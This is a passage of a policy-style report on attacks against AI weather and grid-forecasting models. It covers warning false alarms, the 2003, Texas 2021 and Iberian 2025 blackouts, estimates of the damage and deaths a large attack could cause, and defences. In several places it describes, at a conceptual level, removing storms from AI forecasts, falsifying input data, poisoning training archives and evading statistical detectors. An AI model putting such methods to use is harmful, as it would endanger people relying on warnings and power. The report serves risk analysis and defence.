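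Other studies disagree just as much. In an experiment reviewed by Lim and colleagues, LeClerc and Joslyn found that fewer false alarms did not significantly increase compliance with winter weather warnings. Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms and missed events both reduced trust in the US National Weather Service. If that is right, a weather service cannot protect its reputation just by warning less often.

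In Ukraine, air-raid alerts helped prevent as many as 45% of casualties in the first months of the war but lost some of their effect over time, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023). That may reflect fatigue with frequent alerts more than distrust of false ones. Being open about mistakes can reduce scepticism and increase trust in both the message and the agency that sends it, the UCL Warning Research Centre advises in *False alarms and near misses* (2023).

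### If somebody chose the moment

All of these failures were accidents, and the tornado studies concern forecasts that nobody had tampered with. An attacker could choose the day, the place and whether the error causes a missed warning or a false alarm. An accidental error in a storm forecast usually does no harm because there is usually no storm, but an attacker could wait for a dangerous storm and remove it from the forecast.

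Valencia suggests that the error would not have to last long. Most of the victims disappeared within an hour, so a delay of an hour or two at the right time could be as deadly as no warning. In simulations, researchers have removed storms from an AI weather model's forecast days ahead. A false forecast would not have hidden Valencia's flooded streets and overflowing ravines, but it might have given hesitant officials another reason to wait. Because the forecast they had was correct, the case can't show whether a false one would have delayed them further.

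The death tolls are therefore not estimates of the harm an attack would do. They include people whom no warning would have saved, and the failures in the two floods would have occurred even if every computer had been secure. The earthquake in Türkiye shows that an error in an automatic system can leave millions of people without an adequate warning, but it is little evidence of how easily somebody could cause that error.

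Wearing down public trust through a forecast model would also take persistence. Suppose an area issues 40 tornado warnings over several years, of which 30 are false, a ratio of 75%. To raise the ratio to 85%, an attacker would have to cause 27 more false warnings:

(30 + 27) ÷ (40 + 27) ≈ 85%

Forecasters would have to accept all 27 without investigating why the model kept predicting storms that never formed. Setting off sirens directly, as somebody did in Dallas, would be quicker. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state, repeated false alarms from a siren system have made some residents hesitate. One told Nautilus that if the siren sounded now, she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

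People may also react differently to a deliberate false alarm. Many of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed distinguished between a warning that was reasonable at the time and one that was never justified. A tornado warning usually comes with a real storm, so people can see why forecasters were worried, whereas a faked one might come under a clear sky. The distinction did not predict who took shelter, but respondents were judging forecasters' mistakes and equipment faults, not sabotage.

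## What blackouts have shown about blind control rooms and cascading harm

Large blackouts, like failed flood warnings, have mostly been accidents. The three described here, in North America in 2003, Texas in 2021, and Spain and Portugal in 2025, each cut off power to millions of people, far more than the cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid did. Investigators traced none of them to an attack. Unlike the simulations, these blackouts provide evidence of how operators react when their tools stop showing the true state of the grid, and of what happens to people when the power fails.

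### How losing one line can black out a city

Suppose three identical lines carry 240 megawatts into a city, 80 on each, and each line has a limit of 100. If a storm brings down one line, the other two have to carry 120 each, so they disconnect and the city goes dark. For identical lines, the N-1 rule therefore limits the total to what the remaining lines could carry:

total flow ≤ (number of lines − 1) × limit of one line = 2 × 100 = 200 megawatts

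Now suppose the operator's software shows a total of 200 megawatts when the real flow is 240. The operator wrongly believes that the grid meets the N-1 rule. Each line is carrying 80 megawatts, well within its limit, so nothing looks wrong. If a line then fails, the city loses all 240 megawatts. With the correct figure, the operator could have prevented this by starting a power plant in the city or, as a last resort, cutting off 40 megawatts of demand.

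The example simplifies real cascades. Power divides between lines according to their length and construction, not equally. An overloaded line may also stay in service for many minutes while it heats up and sags, which gives operators time to act if they know about the overload. The example leaves out both voltage and power plants, which disconnect to avoid damage when conditions become too abnormal. It also assumes that a line within its limit is safe, which was not true in Ohio in 2003.

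### An afternoon without alarms in Ohio

The blackout of 14 August 2003 hit an area of the northeastern United States and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. The official account, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), describes failures in two control rooms. One belonged to FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio. The other belonged to MISO, a regional coordinator that was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy and its neighbours and warn them of danger.

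At MISO, the state estimation software failed at about 12:15. It could not find a state of the grid that fitted the readings because it still listed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst turned off the setting that ran the calculation every five minutes while he corrected the error, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. Staff noticed at about 14:40, but the calculation failed again because another line had disconnected and the software had not received the change. It was not fully back in automatic operation until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began. For most of the afternoon, MISO had no effective way to check whether the grid met the N-1 rule.

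FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14. Operators relied on it to alert them when a line disconnected or a reading passed its limit, but nothing alerted them that it had stopped. Two servers then failed, and screens sometimes took as long as 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. Computer staff restarted a server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the fault. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the operators still did not know about the alarm failure.

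The table sets events on the grid beside what the control rooms knew. The percentages are of each line's emergency limit.

| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are low, but no major FirstEnergy line has failed | FirstEnergy's alarms stop |
| 15:05 | A major line fails at 44% of its limit, and the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO notices |
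| 15:32 | A second line fails at 88% | MISO sees an overload and phones FirstEnergy four minutes later |
| 15:41 | A third line fails at 93% | FirstEnergy's operators begin to realise that they are in trouble |
| 15:39 to 16:05 | Smaller lines fail one after another, and parts of the Akron area lose power | Nobody cuts off customers to relieve the lines |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line, heavily overloaded, disconnects | Operators can no longer stop the cascade |
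| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have disconnected | |

The first three major lines failed while within their limits because they touched trees that had grown too tall. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. When the second line failed, the load on the third rose from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%, which was still below its emergency limit.

FirstEnergy's computers collected accurate readings for most of this time and sent them to its neighbours. The operators could have found the failed lines by searching their screens, but without alarms they saw no reason to. AEP, a neighbouring utility, phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 15:19 to confirm it. FirstEnergy's operator answered that he had received no alarm and saw no problem. A nuclear plant phoned three times to report voltage spikes. As late as 15:56, FirstEnergy's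 staff thought the trouble was on AEP's grid.

Experienced staff and calls between neighbouring grid operators are among the main safeguards against a manipulated forecast or a false grid estimate. In Ohio, both failed for more than an hour because the operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong. An attacker who silenced a warning tool might get the same result without falsifying any meter readings.

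FirstEnergy's control room was badly run, though. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies and no wall map of the grid, and they rarely shared what callers had told them. They also did not check whether the grid still met the N-1 rule after losing an important power plant at 13:31. Software that is wrong for an afternoon would do less damage in a better-run control room, or on a grid where the trees near power lines are kept trimmed.

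Demand forecasts for the area had been too low from 11 to 14 August, and one operator told a power plant that afternoon, "We got a way bigger load than we thought we would have." The investigators do not list the low forecasts among the main causes. The grid still met the N-1 rule until the first major line failed.

They did conclude that FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth major line disconnected. That was about an eighth of the demand the company was serving, and 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts in the area the blackout affected. An adviser at the federal energy regulator said the blackout would then have been "a local Ohio problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

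Automatic equipment then spread the failure faster than anyone could respond. The fourth major line had not touched a tree. Its protective relay measured high current and low voltage, as it would during a distant short circuit, and disconnected the line as designed. Over the next five minutes, similar relays disconnected 13 more important lines. The Task Force thought that without these relays the grid might have held for another 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for operators to recognise the problem and cut off some demand.

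### Forecast error and frozen plants in Texas

In Texas in February 2021, operators knew they were short of power but could not get more. ERCOT later estimated that demand would have reached almost 77 gigawatts if every customer had stayed connected, about 10 gigawatts more than in its most extreme scenario for that winter.

The loss of supply was much larger. A joint inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, found that an average of 34 gigawatts of expected generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days. Freezing equipment caused 44% of the plant failures and reductions in output across Texas and neighbouring states, and fuel problems caused 31%. Most of the fuel problems involved natural gas. Wells and processing equipment froze, and some gas facilities stopped because utilities had cut off their electricity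 to save power, which left gas-fired power plants with even less fuel.

Early on 15 February, the Texas grid's frequency fell from 60 cycles per second to about 59.3. It stayed below 59.4 for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, many more power plants would have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have collapsed. Operators prevented this by ordering utilities to cut off customers, which removed up to 20 gigawatts of demand. They intended to rotate the outages so that nobody would be without power for long. But the shortage was so large, and so many circuits supplied hospitals and other essential services, that utilities had few other circuits to rotate the outages among, and some homes had no power for days.

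A better seasonal forecast could have given ERCOT reason to postpone maintenance and press plant owners to protect their equipment from the cold, but it would not have thawed frozen gas wells. Forecast error worsened the shortage but was not its main cause. A falsified forecast would probably have a similar effect, and do the most damage when operators have no other plants to call on, as in the Swiss simulations.

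### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain and Portugal

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 happened too fast for anyone in a control room to respond. A panel of grid operators and regulators published its final findings in March 2026, summarised in *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. The panel calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by voltage that rose too high.

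High-voltage lines push voltage up when they carry little power. Power plants hold it down by absorbing reactive power, and so do large coils called shunt reactors. Several of these defences were weak in Spain that day:

- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. When their output fell, they absorbed less.
- Some conventional power plants did not absorb as much as the rules required.
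- Staff had to connect the shunt reactors manually. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and they had no time to connect the rest.
- Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. This left little room before plants would disconnect to protect themselves, and many had protection settings that did not meet the requirements or the needs of the grid.

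Operators had also been dealing with power oscillations that morning. Their countermeasures worked but raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range.

At 12:32:57, plants producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 in several provinces one second after that. As each plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid. By 12:33:24, according to Enlit World, the last alternating-current connections to France and Morocco had disconnected, 27 seconds after the loss in Granada.

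Those first three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, less than a tenth of Spain's demand. Digital Substation puts the final loss at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, the entire demand of both mainland grids. Automatic load shedding, which could have contained the Ohio blackout, started but could not stop this collapse. It was the wrong measure for this problem because it is designed for a shortage of power, and cutting off customers also reduces the flow on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

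The inquiry into the Iberian blackout traces the failure to how several kinds of power plant were set up to control voltage and when they were set to disconnect. This supports *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, which rejects the popular explanation that Spain simply had too much renewable energy.

Such a cascade moves too fast for operators to respond, so an attacker would gain nothing by misleading them once it had begun. False information could matter only earlier, while staff were deciding which plants to run and how many shunt reactors to connect. An automatic controller, with or without AI, could respond within seconds and might have connected the remaining reactors in time. But if its measurements were false, it could make the problem worse just as quickly, and nobody would have time to overrule it.

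### How the harm spreads to other services

Blackouts first affect people by stopping transport. In the 2003 blackout, New York's subway trains stopped with hundreds of thousands of passengers on board, and traffic lights went out across the city. In Spain's 2025 blackout, rescuers evacuated about 35,000 people from stranded trains, according to the government. Lifts stop between floors, and drivers cannot refuel because petrol pumps need electricity.

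Phones usually last longer, because mobile masts have batteries and some have generators. In Spain and Portugal, many masts ran out of power during the afternoon, so people lost contact with relatives and emergency services hours after the blackout began. People can also miss public warnings, many of which now arrive by phone. A storm that causes a blackout can therefore make it harder to warn people about the flood that follows.

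Water supply depends on electric pumps. In Cleveland, the 2003 blackout stopped the pumping stations and left some residents without water. Detroit's system, which supplied about 4 million people, lost pressure, and residents had to boil their water for several days because contamination can enter pipes when the pressure drops. In a University of Houston survey after the Texas freeze, 69% of respondents had lost power, for an average of 42 hours, and almost half had lost running water, for an average of 52 hours. Frozen and burst pipes caused part of that water loss, so some homes would have had no water even with power.

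Heating fails even in many homes without electric heaters, because gas boilers and furnaces need electricity for their fans, pumps and controls. Some people then burn fuel indoors or run a generator too close to the house, and the carbon monoxide can kill them. In Galicia, in northwestern Spain, three members of one family died during the 2025 blackout, apparently poisoned by generator fumes.

Patients who depend on equipment at home may be in more immediate danger than those in hospitals, which have backup generators. David Prezant and colleagues studied how the 2003 blackout affected New York's health services. Ambulance calls rose by 58% over the first two days. At one large hospital in the Bronx, 65 people came to the emergency department because their breathing equipment, such as a ventilator or oxygen machine, had stopped working, and the hospital admitted 37 of them. It had seen no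 such cases just before or after the blackout.

Estimates of the financial cost vary widely. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force gives a range of $4 billion to $10 billion for the 2003 blackout's cost to the United States. In Canada, economic output fell by 0.7% that August, with a net loss of 18.9 million working hours. Spain's main employers' federation put the cost of the 2025 blackout at about €1.6 billion. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated losses of $80 billion to $130 billion from the Texas freeze, but that figure includes damage from the cold itself, so it is a poor guide to what a blackout of the same length would cost in mild weather.

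### Counting the deaths

Death certificates attribute few deaths to blackouts. If someone with heart disease climbs 15 flights of stairs in the heat during a blackout and dies, the certificate will probably give heart disease as the cause. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are how many more people died than normally would at that time of year in similar weather.

Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated in *Lights Out* (2012) that deaths in New York rose by 28% during the 2003 blackout, or about 90 additional deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, rising by 122%, although the small numbers make that figure uncertain (the 95% confidence range is 28 to 287%). Deaths from disease rose by 25% (12 to 41%). Because disease normally causes far more deaths than accidents, it accounted for most of the excess. Power was back throughout the city in little more than a day,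 so even a fairly short blackout can kill people on this scale if it hits a large city in hot weather.

The official death count for the 2021 Texas winter storm is far lower than a statistical estimate. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Exposure to extreme cold caused 161 of them and carbon monoxide 19, while others resulted from road accidents, fires, falls and existing illnesses. BuzzFeed News compared the number of deaths in the state with the number expected and estimated about 700 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978.

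Neither Texas figure separates the effect of the blackout from that of the cold. Some people would have died in the storm even with their heating on, and the roads would have been icy anyway. The New York estimate is better evidence about blackouts because Anderson and Bell took the outdoor temperature into account. Their estimate still includes the effect of apartments getting hot without air conditioning, but the blackout caused that too.

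The danger therefore depends heavily on the weather. Spain and Portugal lost power on a mild spring day, when few people needed heating or air conditioning to stay safe. Demand is highest in extreme heat or cold, so a grid is most likely to run short of power when people most need it.

### What stops a cascade and brings the power back

The 2003 cascade stopped partly because disturbances weaken with distance, and partly because it reached areas with stronger networks. Where many high-voltage lines share the load, a sudden surge adds less to each one. Line failures also cut the affected area off from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed on.

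The area that had separated then broke into islands, sections of grid that no longer exchange power with their surroundings. An island survives if its supply and demand can balance. For example, one with 1,000 megawatts of demand and 800 of supply will collapse unless it quickly loses 200 megawatts of demand. Automatic load shedding can remove that demand by cutting off blocks of customers when the frequency falls. In 2003 most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept their power as one island, and about half of the demand in western New York stayed connected in another.

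Relays that shed load usually measure frequency where they are installed. They do not depend on a demand forecast or the control room's estimate of the grid, so an attacker who falsified either would not disable them. This makes them a useful last defence against false data. However, they cannot stop every kind of cascade, as the blackout in Spain showed.

Restoring power after a total blackout is slow because most power plants need electricity to start. Operators begin with plants that can start without it, often hydroelectric ones, in a process called a black start. They use the first plant to energise a line, connect some customers and start another plant, gradually building an island, a section of the grid that runs separately from the rest. Operators have to match the frequency and voltage of two islands before joining them, or the connection could damage equipment.

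Spain had eight such islands running by 15:30, three hours after the blackout, although some first attempts had failed, according to Power Peak Digest. The connections to France and Morocco also helped, according to *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from the European energy regulators' agency, ACER. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00. The last supplies returned around 17 hours after the collapse, according to UKERC. After the 2003 blackout, some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week because the province was still short of power.

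Operators also need to know how much demand will return with each group of customers they reconnect. After a long outage, demand can be well above normal because heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners all start at once. If operators underestimate it, the newly powered section of the grid can collapse and they have to start again. Chao and colleagues targeted this weakness in a simulation by falsifying weather data during the recovery of a local network. False weather data could therefore distort demand forecasts and prolong a blackout that had another cause.

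## Estimates of how bad a large attack could be

No attacker has caused a blackout as large as the accidental ones in 2003 and 2025. Estimates of the harm such an attack would do come from scenarios in which researchers assume that an attack succeeds and work out the consequences. Two of these scenarios concern the US grid, which serves over 330 million people according to *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

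### What $100 billion of damage would take

The more recent scenario starts from the damage and works backwards. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, Matthew van der Merwe considers an attack in which AI helps the attackers do $100 billion of economic damage. He estimates that this would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week:

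100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days

$100 billion ÷ 700 million ≈ $143 per person per day

GovAI estimates that this would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack on record. The 2015 attack in Ukraine allows a rough check. It cut off 225,000 customers for at most six hours, or about 56,000 customer-days, and 700 million is about 12,000 times as many. Counting people would lower the ratio, since one customer account may serve a whole family, but some of the outages lasted only an hour, which would raise it.

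The size of that gap doesn't prove that a larger attack is impossible, since attackers may not have wanted one. GovAI found no single technical obstacle whose removal would make a larger attack feasible. It concluded that attackers are limited most by operational capacity, meaning the ability to coordinate many different skills against dozens or hundreds of targets.

The more targets an attack must hit, the less likely it is to succeed at all of them. If attackers had a hypothetical 90% chance of success at each target, their chance of succeeding at all of them would be 73% for three targets but about 0.5% for 50. The real odds would fall less steeply, because attackers can try more targets than they need, and targets that share a supplier may share a weakness. Even so, every extra target takes work and gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

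AI could relax this limit by doing some of the work, as it did in the 2025 intrusions that Anthropic reported, though only a few of those succeeded. GovAI still concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed specifically at it. An AI system that let less skilled attackers black out almost a third of the country would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to cause such a blackout. The prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them outside active conflict, but may not during one. Georgia Tech attributes the January 2026 blackout in Caracas, during the US operation to seize Venezuela's president, to manipulated industrial controls.

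GovAI says attacks that do $10 billion of damage are qualitatively easier, and suggests that they may be a more useful threshold for action. At the same cost per person, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week or 70 million for a day. That is still more than 1,000 times the size of the Ukrainian attack, but the 2003 blackout, which was an accident, cost the United States that much by the upper estimate. Known attacks remain much smaller. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* relays news that Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days in July 2026, but the N-1 rule prepares a grid for the loss of one plant.

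### The Lloyd's blackout

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, starts with a hypothetical attack and estimates its cost. In the scenario, malicious software strikes in July and damages 50 of the nearly 700 generators that Lloyd's counts in the northeastern United States. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, DC, which together have 93 million people.

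The scenario has three versions. In the mildest, 90% of the region has power again after two weeks, but about half has it back within three days, so the average person is without it for less than four days. The table uses these averages so that the versions can be compared with GovAI's blackout. The last two columns show the cost per person-day without power.

| Scenario | People | Average days without power | Direct loss | Five-year loss of economic output | Direct loss per person per day | Five-year loss per person per day |
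|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, mildest | 93 million | 3.8 | $61 billion | $243 billion | $173 | $691 |
| Lloyd's, middle | 93 million | 8.1 | $130 billion | $544 billion | $173 | $724 |
| Lloyd's, extreme | 93 million | 13.8 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | $173 | $796 |
| GovAI | 100 million | 7 | $100 billion in economic damage | | $143 | |

GovAI's blackout is about the same size as the middle version, and the two estimates of immediate cost are close, at $143 and $173. "Roughly a week" could mean six days, which would raise the $143 to $167 and close most of the gap. Prices have risen since 2015, so the gap is somewhat wider in today's money.

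The much larger figures use a broader measure, the loss over five years, which includes sales that businesses elsewhere lose when their suppliers or customers have no power, and lasting changes such as companies moving away. The headline figure of $1 trillion combines that measure with the most extreme version of the attack. Most of the tenfold difference between this figure and GovAI's $100 billion comes from what each study counts and how long the power is off.

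The direct loss per person is the same in every version because of how Lloyd's calculated it. According to Lloyd's' *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), the researchers multiplied the electricity that customers did not receive by its value to them. Homes and businesses in the region together use about 28 kilowatt-hours per resident per day, and the average value works out at $6.18 per kilowatt-hour:

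28 × $6.18 ≈ $173

Losses vary widely around that average. Shops and wholesalers use 4% of the electricity but account for almost a quarter of the direct loss, because each missing kilowatt-hour costs them $37, compared with about $2 for a household.

These values come from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, since no equally detailed one existed for the United States, and they cover outages of at most 48 hours. The cost per kilowatt-hour is highest at the start of an outage (for shops it averages $81 over the first four hours). Lloyd's expected it to keep falling after two days but used the 48-hour value for the whole blackout as a worst case. That could make the cost estimates for the longer versions too high, although a survey about two days without power may leave out the harm that starts when water, food or medicine runs out.

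The mildest and middle versions start with the same 50 damaged generators, but in the middle version the power returns more slowly and the cost more than doubles. In the scenario, parts of New York City stay dark for up to two weeks because utilities don't know what damaged the generators and are afraid to reconnect others.

Lloyd's and GovAI disagree about what attackers would need to do. In the Lloyd's scenario, "a relatively small team" causes all the damage by exploiting technology that many sites share. GovAI expects that attackers would need to coordinate many different attacks. Actual attacks so far fit GovAI's view better, but a grid whose operators all bought the same software would be closer to the one in the Lloyd's scenario.

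### When the power fails in a heatwave

The Lloyd's method gives a kilowatt-hour the same value in July as in October, but the number of deaths in a blackout depends much more on the weather. Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated five-day heatwaves in three US cities, with and without power. In the blackout simulations, everyone loses power for 48 hours, and it returns gradually over the next 72.

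| City | Homes with central air conditioning | Heat deaths, power on | Heat deaths, power off | Emergency visits, power on | Emergency visits, power off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 94% | 2 | 6 | 76 | 12,540 |
| Detroit | 53% | 107 | 221 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Phoenix | 99% | 19 | 13,250 | 260 | 816,570 |

The paper puts the rise in Phoenix at "about 700%", but its own figures make it about 700-fold.

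To get these numbers, Stone and colleagues simulated the temperature outdoors and inside each type of home, and used surveys of how people spend their days to estimate the heat each resident would experience. Published statistics relate deaths only to outdoor temperature. They therefore converted each resident's heat exposure during the blackout into the outdoor temperature that would have caused the same exposure with the power on, and looked up the risk of death for that temperature.

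This conversion makes the Phoenix result doubtful. Air conditioning keeps a home at nearly the same temperature whatever the weather. If a home warmed by only 0.1 degrees for each extra degree outside, a rise of 6 degrees indoors, about the average increase in Phoenix, would count as a rise of 60 degrees outside. The death toll suggests that something like this happened. About 12 in every 100,000 Americans die in an ordinary five days, but in the model 917 in every 100,000 die in Phoenix, about 75 times as many. The published curve for Phoenix covers average temperatures from about 33 to 41 °C, and each degree raises the risk of death by 5.5%. If everybody's risk rose equally, a 75-fold increase would take about 80 extra degrees, far beyond the temperatures the curve covers.

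Stone and colleagues compare their result with deaths among homeless people in the Phoenix area, 130 of whom died from heat in 2021 out of about 8,200. That is 1,580 per 100,000 over the whole warm season. Spread evenly over five months, it comes to about 53 per 100,000 every five days, or roughly 760 deaths if the same rate applied across Phoenix. The true number could be higher, since heat deaths cluster in the hottest weeks, or lower, since homeless people are often in worse health. Even 760 deaths would be 40 times the estimate with the power on.

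The model also assumes that everyone stays at home. Many people would leave for somewhere cooler if the blackout were local, and governments could evacuate the most vulnerable or bring generators to cooling centres. But the model could also underestimate deaths, because its risk curves come from periods when hospitals had electricity and room for patients. Phoenix has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds, and its cooling centres could hold at most 1 or 2% of the population. The results for Atlanta and Detroit, where deaths double or triple, depend on much smaller rises in indoor temperature and are easier to believe.

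### Why the harms multiply

A blackout during a heatwave can kill many more people than the two would if they happened separately, because the blackout cuts off the air conditioning that keeps heat deaths low. A blackout on a mild day causes almost no heat deaths, and a heatwave causes relatively few in a city with working air conditioning. The cities that depend most on air conditioning are therefore at the greatest risk from the combination.

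The risk also compounds with temperature. On the Detroit curve, each extra degree raises the risk of death by about 12%. Five extra degrees raise it by 73%, whether they come from the weather or from losing air conditioning. If both happen, the ten extra degrees raise it by 200%, whereas adding the two separate increases would give less than 150%.

Help then becomes harder to get just as more people need it. In the Lloyd's scenario, the emergency number still works, but most people cannot call it once the mobile networks fail.

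A grid collapse is more likely during a heatwave because heat strains the grid. Stone and colleagues counted large US outages from 2015 to 2021, and most happened in summer. Suppose a city has a severe heatwave on 2% of days and a grid collapse on 0.1%. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide on 0.002% of days. If a collapse were ten times as likely on a heatwave day as on an average day, they would coincide on 0.02% of days.

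A suppressed forecast could make blackouts and heatwaves coincide even more often. Residents and health services may prepare for heat using the same forecast as grid operators, so if someone falsified it, the control room might have too few power plants ready on a day when few people had stored water or arranged to check on an elderly neighbour.

If a false forecast raised the chance of a blackout like the one simulated for Detroit from 1% to 20%, the expected number of deaths would rise by 19% of the difference between 221 and 107, or about 22. This doesn't count people who would have been safer with a warning. The assumed increase is high, though, because the simulated attacks on demand forecasts led only to load shedding. The grid would have to collapse for a whole city to lose power for two days, and homes heat up much less during an hour or two of rotating outages.

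### How little a scenario says about likelihood

Scenarios usually don't include an estimate of how likely the attack is. An attack that would do $100 billion of damage has an expected loss of $500 million a year if its annual probability is 1 in 200, but $5 million if it is 1 in 20,000. All the numbers in the GovAI and Lloyd's scenarios could be right in either case.

Lloyd's says its scenario is "not likely to occur" and is not a prediction, but also places it within the 1-in-200-year level of risk that insurers must be able to withstand. Using data on 1,102 US outages between 2002 and 2014, Lloyd's estimates in an appendix that an outage leaving 178 terawatt-hours of electricity undelivered happens once in 200 years. Even the extreme version of the scenario leaves less than half that amount undelivered.

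The records behind this estimate contain obvious errors. In one entry, thunderstorms in July 2012 cut off 330,000 megawatts and 153 million customers in a single region, but that region and its neighbour together had a peak demand of 194,000 megawatts and 93 million residents. Perhaps someone entered the number of customers as megawatts. The once-in-200-years outage would equal more than two months of electricity use in those two regions, which is hard to believe. Even accurate records of storm outages would not settle how bad an attack could be, because attackers can choose their targets and may be deterred by fear of retaliation.

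Actual attacks offer no better basis for estimating a probability. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid as of March 2026. That record is consistent with a very small chance of such a breach, but also with a moderate chance and some luck.

### What a failure of grid AI would add

None of these estimates involves an attack on AI that helps run the grid. In GovAI's scenario, AI assists the attacker. The Lloyd's scenario involves no AI, and Stone and colleagues do not specify what causes the blackout. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined how several AI capabilities might affect an electrical grid as their use spreads, but it used only one algorithm and calls its findings suggestive.

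*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that human operators now help prevent attacks from causing physical damage and help systems recover, and that replacing them with AI could weaken both protections. The argument is general and includes no measurements, but the manual recovery in Ukraine in 2015 supports the claim that operators help systems recover.

In the scenarios, AI could reduce the number of targets an attacker needs. If many control rooms acted on one supplier's forecasts or dispatch model, corrupting that model might influence all of them at once, and operational capacity, which GovAI considers the main limit, would matter less. Grid operators depend on AI far less than that today, and each would still have its reserves and the N-1 rule.

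An AI failure could also make a blackout last longer. Staff who suspected their software was compromised might hesitate to follow its recommendations, much as the utilities in the Lloyd's scenario hesitate to reconnect generators. At the Lloyd's rate of $173 per person a day, one more day without power for all 93 million people would add about $16 billion to the direct loss.

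## Which defences have been tested, and what the rules require

Researchers have tested far more attacks on these systems than defences. For AI weather models, most published measurements of defences are of detectors, which missed many attacks or raised too many false alarms. Grid researchers have measured more defences, but mostly on small simulated networks. The European Union's AI Act names these attacks, but its duties for AI in electricity supply don't begin until December 2027, and much of the official guidance on AI is voluntary.

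### Keeping false readings out

The simplest way to protect a weather station is to make it harder to reach unnoticed. In Paris, where outsiders spotted the false temperatures, the sensor stood behind a low fence and had no camera. A second thermometer a few metres away would also help, because a small heat source held near one barely warms the other. These measures are cheap at one site, but the cost adds up across a national network. They also don't stop someone from altering the readings after they leave the instrument. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a message since the station sent it, but not whether someone artificially changed the temperature around the thermometer.

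Careful quality control can take hours or days, but the forecast has to go out on schedule. Finding false readings late can still keep them out of the archive used to train future models, but it can't protect that day's forecast.

Machine learning might speed this up. *Data driven weather forecasts trained and initialised directly from observations* (2024) describes a prototype that learns how satellite and weather station readings vary together and predicts future readings. A weather service could compare each new reading with the predicted one and investigate large differences. This use is untested because the prototype was designed for forecasting. An attacker might also evade the check by falsifying readings so that they agree with each other.

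Mahendran and colleagues suggest monitoring the model's inputs for statistical shifts and physically implausible values. They accept that an attacker might evade this monitoring, but argue that it still limits what the attacker can do. The GenCast experiment supports them, because the older attacks needed larger changes, which a statistical test would usually have caught. Monitoring therefore at least forces an attacker to use a more sophisticated method.

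False alarms are the main drawback of attack detectors. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises operators to compare a system's false positives with how often real problems occur. In the cyclone study by Deng and colleagues, the adjusted detector caught eight of ten attacks at a setting meant to flag 5% of clean inputs. At that setting, a weather service that runs its model four times a day would get 73 false alarms a year. If somebody attacked once in ten years, staff would face about 900 false alarms for each real alarm.

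Training archives are easier to protect than live data. Mahendran and colleagues point out that AI weather models typically learn from well-documented public records, where alterations would be easy to detect. A utility's private record of past demand has no public copy to check it against, so the utility has to keep its own protected copies. In a 2024 review, Agah and colleagues found that fewer studies of data poisoning than of evasion attacks proposed new ways to make grid models more robust.

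### Using only trusted satellites

A weather service could exclude data from operators it doesn't trust. Imgrund and colleagues recommend this for safety-critical uses such as military and space operations, and accept that it may make forecasts less accurate. How much data a service would lose depends on which operators it distrusts. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 weather satellites run by American agencies, 14 by European ones and 3 by Chinese ones. A European service would lose only three satellites by excluding the Chinese ones, but would lose most of its supply if it also excluded the American ones.

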